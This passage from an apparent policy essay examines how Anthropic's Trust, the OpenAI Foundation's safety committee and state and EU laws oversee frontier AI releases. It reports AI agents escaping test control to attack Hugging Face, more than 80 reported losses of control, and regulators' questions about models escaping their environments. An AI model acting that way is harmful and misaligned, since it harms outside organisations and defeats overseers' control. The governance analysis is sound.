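A vote along these lines would have been a three-to-three tie. Under the charter then in force, loops found, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei could have voted once as a director and again to break the tie in favor of release.

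No public evidence shows that the board split in this way, and Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan might have agreed with the Amodeis about every model. The founders are also hard to blame for the vacancy, because the Trust could have ended it by choosing a director. Finding someone of the right standing without a conflict of interest takes time, as Kreps's resignation suggests. But the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed to go public in late October, and loops had already urged the Trust to fill it.

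It is not clear whether the tie-break survived the listing. If it did not, Delaware's default rule would apply, under which a board acts by a majority of the directors present and a tied motion fails. That would stop the chief executive from using a tie to push through something that needs the board's approval, such as a merger. It would do much less to stop the release of a dangerous model, because Frazier's reading of the prospectus suggests that executives may well be able to release a model without a board vote. If so, a tied motion to stop the release would fail under either rule.

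### The seat the Trust does not fully control

After the listing, one of the Trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays one by TechCrunch, explains that this director is a check on the Trust. When the Trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The employees presumably vote with their Class E shares, which the founders do not hold.

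Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, to sit on the nominating committee, where she can help to check the Trust.

This is probably what Mowshowitz meant in October 2026 when he wrote that the founders, with the employees, can overrule the Trust. The Trust can fill three seats on its own authority, the same number as the founders. The designated director may then have the deciding vote. If she favours a release that the Trust's other three directors oppose, the trustees can try to replace her. If the committee objects and the employees also back her, she stays and the release goes ahead by four votes to three.

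Much therefore depends on how the employees would vote. Those who own stock would gain from a profitable release, just as OpenAI's staff stood to gain from Altman's return. But Anthropic's staff publicly supported a costly refusal in the dispute with the Pentagon, so they might well side with the trustees. A formal vote on one director is also a better way to involve employees than a threat to resign together, since a company can lose the vote without losing its staff.

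The arrangement also has a reasonable purpose, since trustees answer only to one another and could make a foolish appointment or come under pressure from a government. A check by the employees would make it harder for bad trustees to take over the board. But it would also mean that good trustees could rely on only three seats and might have to fight for the fourth.

### Who can change or end the Trust

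The check on the designated director dates from the 2026 listing and affects one seat, but an investor override dating from 2023 could change the Trust itself. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most changes to the Trust to be made with the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But it also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, though Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

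Anthropic's reason for the override was that the Trust was new and the company would probably not get the design right the first time. It wanted the Trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but did not want to be stuck with a mistake. This is a fair argument for an override in the early years, but it weakens as the company gains experience with the Trust and its models become more dangerous. That is presumably why the required majority was supposed to rise.

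In June 2026, Fortune reported that the override still let a supermajority of investors terminate the Trust. The charter in force that autumn did not contain it. loops found only a procedure for converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock, which required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes of stock. The override must therefore have been in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published.

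The charter also referred to an unpublished "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had apparently joined. As loops points out, such an agreement could commit the Trust to appointing directors in a particular way. It may not do so, but outsiders could not check, and loops asked Anthropic to publish both documents. Two weeks later, Bilanz similarly complained that the Trust had enormous influence under undisclosed rules. Anthropic declined to comment on its governance structure when Reuters asked about the prospectus.

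Lichtenberg reports that, under the listing documents, the Trust's share has no expiry date, unlike the founders'. But the prospectus also covers the possibility that the share ceases to exist or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

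It remains unclear who could end the Trust now, whether the 2023 override survived the listing, and what majority it would need. These questions matter more than before because Class F may have shifted much of the control over an override, and so over the trustees, from investors to the founders. If an override needs two thirds of the general vote, public investors cannot reach that without the founders, since Class A shares carry only 49.9 percent. The founders, with 50.1 percent, would need another 16.6 points, or about a third of the Class A votes, and their own Class A shares would provide some of those.

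Other ways of counting shares would give different results. If only Class A shares counted, large investment funds could decide whether an override passed. If every share with a claim on profits counted equally, Amazon and Google could use their combined 28 percent to block an override that needed three quarters. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the clause.

### How an override affects trustees

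Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's, but Fortune notes that they do not believe it resolves the tension between mission and profit. They think trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions, which could include stopping a profitable release they believe is dangerous.

If, for example, investors were prepared to use the override to end the Trust over any decision that cost them more than 10 percent of the company's value, the trustees could safely support a delay that cost 2 percent but would hesitate over one that cost 15 percent. Delaying the most profitable models would cost the most, and a model that can do more for paying customers can usually do more for criminals too. The trustees would therefore be most reluctant to act where a mistake could do the greatest harm.

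The deterrent may be weaker in practice. Organising a supermajority among the investors of a large listed company would take time, and a three-month delay might be over before they voted. Investors would also lose money in a disaster, so some of them might support the trustees if they saw convincing evidence of the danger. A trustee with no stock and a one-year term has little to lose personally, and might accept the end of the Trust to prevent an accident. That would still be a serious loss, because the Trust could not prevent the next one.

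Fried and Reiter assessed Anthropic before its founders gained their special share. If the founders now control any override, trustees have less reason to fear investors who want higher profits, and more reason to avoid a serious conflict with the founders. This helps the mission as long as the founders' judgement is better than the market's. But it leaves the trustees in a weak position if the founders themselves are the problem, as OpenAI's directors believed their chief executive was.

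### What the Trust has done so far

The Trust is documented as using its powers only to appoint directors, including Narasimhan, and new trustees, including Bernanke and Stubbs. It also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, although Delaware law requires it to report to stockholders only every two years. No public account describes the Trust removing a director or using its right to advance notice to stop a transaction.

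Anthropic never expected the trustees to intervene often. It wanted them to focus on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market. If that works, outsiders will see little of what the trustees do.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, so a conflict between a pause and a revenue target may come fairly soon. Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee and would most likely face it first. Narasimhan runs a company that cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it, so he at least has experience waiting to launch a profitable product.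 Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the Trump White House. Neither they nor the trustees who could replace them come from AI safety.

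## A foundation supervised by state attorneys general: OpenAI since 2025

The directors responsible for protecting OpenAI's mission run a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, so state officials supervise them and can sue them. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, after pressing it to drop an earlier restructuring plan. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions on who controls the company and how its directors make safety decisions.

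### What the Foundation owns and controls

The Foundation received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI can dilute this stake by selling new shares to others. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if investors received new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent but was worth about $190 billion. OpenAI has not said whether the 5 percent stake it discussed giving the US government would come out of the Foundation's shares.

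The Foundation controls OpenAI through Class N shares, a separate class that new ordinary shares do not dilute. The terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors.

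The agreement also lets the Foundation remove directors but does not call that power "sole", so other shareholders might be able to remove directors too. They would gain little, because the Foundation would choose the replacements, but repeated removals could make the board hard to run.

Several changes at the company need the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must warn Bonta's office before it consents to the most important ones.

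| Step | What the Foundation can do | Notice the agreement requires to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the company or handing over control | Refuse | 21 days |
| Changing the company's mission | Refuse | 21 days |
| Weakening the rights of OpenAI's Class N shares | Refuse | 21 days |
| Rewriting the company's governance guidelines | Refuse | None |
| Changing the safety committee's authority | Decide for itself | Advance notice, with no set period |
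| Releasing a model | Halt it, through the committee | None |

Notice does not give Bonta a veto over a sale. If his office objected, it would have three weeks to negotiate or go to court, and that period would start only once the Foundation had supplied all the material facts. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, in which case the Foundation would lose most of its powers over the company.

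### How the company must decide questions of safety

The company's directors balance profit and mission on ordinary business, like those of any PBC, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. How much this rule constrains them depends on which questions count as safety. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a campaigner's article, points out that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the term.

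The attorneys general partly filled this gap. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the attorneys general count everything the Safety and Security Committee's members do or decide as a safety issue. The rule therefore applies to any question the committee takes up, even one that the company's directors had treated as ordinary business, such as a cut in computing power for safety research.

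The agreement ties the rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter depart from the usual way a board manages a company. This gives OpenAI another argument against investors who say the PBC statute forbids the rule.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The agreement also called for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, with a copy for Bonta's office. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders do not know which actions need approval.

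OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the board only the weaker power to reverse a decision. But the framework dates from April 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it to reflect the committee's powers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, referred in court to a "final review", which suggests that the committee may already look at models before their release.

The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from its legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has given little sign of how it now regards this promise, which would be about the most expensive it could keep.

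### What the attorneys general can do

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the recapitalization, and secured the right to advance notice of significant governance changes.

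Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The company must also give the office timely information about OpenAI's operations. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a major transaction. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

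The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. If the committee halted a model and the company released it anyway, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. If the Foundation did nothing, Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply, and could use his general powers over charities against the Foundation's directors. But he would first have to learn of the breach, and by then people might have been using the model for weeks.

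If the committee had instead approved the model after a poor briefing, there might be no breach. An attorney general can defend the committee's right to halt a model much more easily than he can make the committee exercise that right.

OpenAI's guardians answer to the attorneys general, whereas those at Ben & Jerry's had no public official to supervise them or to defend them when the owner changed the rules. OpenAI's investors cannot rewrite the Foundation's powers without its consent, and the Foundation's directors cannot safely ignore their purpose. However, neither attorney general can appoint or dismiss a director. Both are elected, and a successor less interested in AI could let the meetings become a formality.

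### Two boards with nearly the same members

Since September 2026 the Foundation has had eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation supervises the company, these nine are largely supervising themselves. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, have no vote on the company's board. To change the company's leadership against the wishes of its board, they would have to persuade the Foundation to replace some of the company's directors. If that takes a simple majority of six, they would need votes from four of the nine.

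The bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised their experience of running large institutions, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. That background is useful for supervising a company, even if the risks were different. But their banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

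Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September. He led research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

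California's agreement with OpenAI required a second director to be on the Foundation's board but not the company's within a year. The text refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone already on both boards should have left the company's board. OpenAI instead enlarged the Foundation's board by adding Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which was produced by campaigners, accepts that this met the requirement.

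A sensible argument for the overlap is that directors who sit on the company's board can follow its plans as they develop, while a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on briefings from the company it supervised. But OpenAI's directors in 2023 governed the whole organisation, and Toner still learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so a board seat may not keep directors well informed.

Kolter's position is a better compromise. He owes no duties to the company's investors, but he can attend every meeting of its board and committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly share. OpenAI could give more of the Foundation's directors the same rights, which would keep most of the benefit of the overlap and remove much of the conflict.

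For now, the agreement relies partly on training directors who serve on both boards. They must take an annual course on their duties to each, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course may help directors who are confused about their duties, but not those who understand them and still find it hard to vote against growth. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what else would preserve the Foundation's independence.

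### The safety committee's first year

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that there had been no pushback.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to hurt the business much. Holding a model for a week because test results are missing is useful, but it takes much less resolve than stopping a finished product that investors are waiting for.

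The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the whole arrangement, but the description is still odd because the nonprofit can halt the company's models.

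The Foundation could afford more staff. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and thirty investigators costing $1 million each would take 3 percent of that. The company must also provide, free of charge, the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

If the committee lacks staff, it is most likely because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on them. The committee needs at least some staff of its own, because borrowed staff would have to investigate their own employer.

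### The Hugging Face incident

Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's reports and press coverage to reconstruct what happened before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, a team noticed that agents were communicating with one another, but the team did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

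Outsiders do not know whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. Its power to halt a release would not have helped, because the agents were running on experimental models still in testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer testing conditions, but only if someone had told it about the warning signs.

Afterwards OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused some work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security requirements, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The committee's role in either decision is unclear.

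The attorneys general acted more visibly. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states also demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

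On 16 November, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to.

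OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta still has to prove his allegations.

His suit is only weak evidence that supervising a charity works, because it relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against a company that no charity controls. The 2025 agreement entitled his office to timely information, yet he needed subpoenas, and he says even those produced little beyond what was already public. OpenAI's charitable status also complicates his suit, because the Foundation is a defendant and any penalty it paid would come out of money meant for the public.

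### Too close to the company, or too free of investors

Campaigners mostly think the Foundation is too close to the company. *OpenAI Report Card* finds that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and judged OpenAI compliant, or presumably compliant, with 13. It thought OpenAI might be breaching three: the requirement that safety decisions be based only on the mission, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent.

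The campaign's case is strongest on resources, because it found no sign of the staff it was looking for. Its case on the mission-only rule relies mainly on the Hugging Face incident and other failures, which don't show what the directors considered or whether anyone asked them to consider anything.

When the restructuring took effect, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's two formal model delays are now some evidence that it has, unless the company would have delayed those models anyway.

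The final terms are clearly better for the public than the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. In 2025, Not For Private Gain welcomed the mission-only rule, but it still regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public compared with OpenAI's previous structure.

Fried and Reiter worry about investors instead. They write that OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 but that its origins as a regulated nonprofit made this difficult. Investors still cannot override the directors, so Fried and Reiter call the directors "fully insulated", as they were in 2023. On this view, the attorneys general increased the risk to investors by helping to keep the guardians in place. They predict that few companies will deliberately choose such a structure, and note that OpenAI ended up with it only because it began as a nonprofit.

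Both criticisms can be right, because Fried and Reiter are concerned with what the directors are allowed to do, and the campaigners with what they are likely to do. Investors could not vote out a Foundation board that halted a profitable model. But nine of the board's eleven members also help to run the company that would sell the model, so halting it would take unusual determination.

### What a stock market listing could change

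By July 2026, OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing, and in August its finance chief told employees it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not end the agreements with the states. OpenAI would still need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N shares. It would also need approval to create other shares that can vote on directors, except for some issues of its Class B stock. But large investors could ask for changes before they buy, as OpenAI's funders did in 2024, and most of the Foundation's directors would be on both sides of that negotiation.

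The contract behind the safety committee's approval right looks like the most vulnerable part of the structure. The company and the Foundation can amend it between themselves and must then give Bonta's office a copy "promptly". They must notify him in advance if the committee's authority changes materially, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. They might also argue that narrowing the list of actions that need approval is not a material change. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing.

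A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell its ordinary shares, and Bracy points out that it could sell all of them and still control the board. She presents this as a risk to investors, because a body with no money in their company would then control it. But selling the shares could help the mission. If the Foundation holds $190 billion of OpenAI's stock and halting a model cuts the share price by a tenth, it loses $19 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other grants. Its directors could sincerely believe that protecting those grants serves humanity too. They would have less reason to hesitate to halt a model if the Foundation had moved its money into other investments.

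Investors will want to know when the committee can stop a product they are paying for. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations to which Bracy belongs, has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks. It wants the commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI does so. A good prospectus would define what counts as a safety decision and describe the committee's contract, which would help the public as much as investors. But Anthropic went public without making clear whether its investors could still end the Trust, so OpenAI's prospectus may leave similar questions unanswered.

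## Outside regulators, auditors and mandatory disclosure

In May 2024, six months after losing their seats on OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that no board could safeguard advanced AI alone. *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* argues that the pressure to make a profit is too strong for companies developing advanced AI to regulate themselves, and that governments need to start building effective rules. Their main example was OpenAI, which had tried an unusual structure to protect its mission and, in their view, still could not govern itself.

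They had an obvious reason to blame the structure, since the other explanation is that they used it badly. But whoever was at fault in 2023, a safeguard that works only if part-time directors handle a crisis very skillfully is a poor one for the public to rely on.

Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on most companies installing mission guardians voluntarily. Guardians at one or two companies also do little to restrain the rest, whereas a law can bind rivals too. If a law forced the careless rival in the earlier example to cut its product's accident risk from 3 percent to the careful company's 1 percent, the risk would be at most 1 percent if the careful company held back. Its directors could then no longer defend a release by arguing that the rival's product is riskier.

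### What three American states require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

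Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then "implement, and comply with" it, according to the California Legislature's analysis. This makes a company's safety promises legally binding. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its latest models and had not done so, which could breach the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But each company writes its own framework and can later weaken its promises if it publishes the change and its reasons.

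Developers must also publish a report before they release a new model. Every three months, large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. That requirement is valuable because a model can do harm long before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody gets hurt, the developer may have to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face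 attack.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. This protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

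New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

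A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it can exclude a dangerous laboratory that has no product to sell. Investors valued Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product. Under SB 53, such a company would have only the lighter duties that apply to every developer of a sufficiently large model.

Just Security notes that neither California nor New York lets its regulators halt a release or require particular safeguards. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to the same governor asking for shutdown controls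 and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

The federal government could still override the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Supporters of an override reasonably object that AI laws in general could leave companies following fifty different sets of rules. But a developer could satisfy the incident rules in both California and New York by meeting the shorter deadline each time. Goldblatt notes that federal rules for these companies do not yet exist, so an override without a replacement would leave American developers with hardly any rules written for advanced AI.

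### What Europe can compel

The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations of a model and restrict that model's access to the European market, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Can officials restrict a model? | Largest fine |
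|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | No | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes | 3 percent of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher |

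The European deadlines come from a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up about 47 percent from the second quarter, when it had grown about 144 percent. Those figures imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of the year. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, and the largest fine the Commission could impose the following year will be about $1.5 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that amount in eight days, and the amount of California's $1 million fine in eight minutes.

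The maximum fine of $1.5 billion might not change a company's decision about releasing a model. If a three-month delay costs $3 billion, as in an earlier example, the company would save money by releasing the model on time even if it were certain to be fined that much. Losing access to European customers could cost much more, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, so a developer cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. It can only keep its models off that market, as Meta did with one model in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. Withholding a dangerous model would protect Europeans from some misuse of it, but not from a cyberattack by a model running outside Europe.

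### The investigations of 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act, judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, officials asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

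Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may have no case, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, since the agents reached the real internet, though neither company had meant to test anything there. If the exemption applies, the strictest AI law in force will do little to regulate testing, the stage at which the worst known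 accidents have happened.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, the agency confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

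Regulators can use deception law to punish a company that exaggerates its safeguards, but not one that makes no promises about them. If regulators relied on deception law alone, companies would have a reason to say less about safety. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

The FTC's investigation also shows why people worry about governments misusing these powers. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC sent demands for the company's executives to testify. The same administration had tried to drive Anthropic out of government work after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demands appear to confirm this. The evidence is mixed, though, and the investigation could be justified even if it was timed to hurt Anthropic. The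 FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI, said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify, and had real incidents to ask about.

The California Department of Justice has sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Regulators cannot rely on a company to promptly report an incident it does not know about.

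Four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, brought a broader case under the same unfair competition law a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it covers developers that have no mission board. The groups must first show that they lost money or property, which the law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. They may argue that they spent money responding to the companies' conduct, an argument California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. If the groups are allowed to sue, a judge would still have to decide what safe AI development requires, with little guidance from the statute.

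### How far the law can help a board

Outside regulation helps with all five conditions for a working board (information, willingness, legal backing, enforcement and lasting powers), but very unevenly.

SB 53 does a good deal to keep boards informed. It requires a large developer to have an anonymous channel for safety concerns and to share the reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to show it to that person. If this rule had existed in 2023, OpenAI's outside directors might have received some of the safety allegations without needing Sutskever's secret memo. But a quarterly report can arrive too late to inform a decision on a particular release.

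The European code is more detailed about how a company organises itself. It requires a developer to decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system functions, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These people must get enough staff, money, computing power and information, and the company's management bodies must oversee this. OpenAI's safety committee apparently has no full-time staff of its own, and a regulator could ask how that fits with this commitment.

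Legislation makes the most difference by giving directors legal backing. Directors of a public benefit corporation may balance safety against profit however they like, within reason, but they may not break the law because it is profitable. If a safety framework is legally binding, a director who objects to skipping a test can tell her colleagues that skipping it is illegal and that their liability waiver would not cover it, instead of having to persuade them that the test is worth the delay.

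Directors can also be sued for making no effort to monitor safety. In 2015, three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue Blue Bell's directors because, on the facts alleged, they had made no effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring food safety. A director of an AI company who left all compliance with safety law to the executives might face a similar claim. However, the standard is low, and a board that receives regular briefings will usually meet it, even if the briefings are poor.

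Although a law cannot make directors brave, it can reduce the need for courage by penalizing reckless releases or by letting a regulator stop a release when the board will not. California's and New York's laws penalize reckless releases only weakly and do not let a regulator stop them. The European Commission can do both once a model is on the European market.

A law that covers every laboratory would also help a board to stand by a safety decision. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue the same work at Microsoft. If the directors had been delaying a model to meet a legal requirement that also bound Microsoft, moving there would not have got it released sooner. But this works only for decisions that the law requires. A board that wanted to be more careful than the law required, or to dismiss a popular chief executive, would still face the same threat.

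A statute is more durable than a charter because investors cannot negotiate it away in a funding round, but they can try to change the legislature. Greg Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules on AI, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side. A mission written into law therefore depends on elections, and the companies have a lot of money to spend on them.

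### Auditors and resident inspectors

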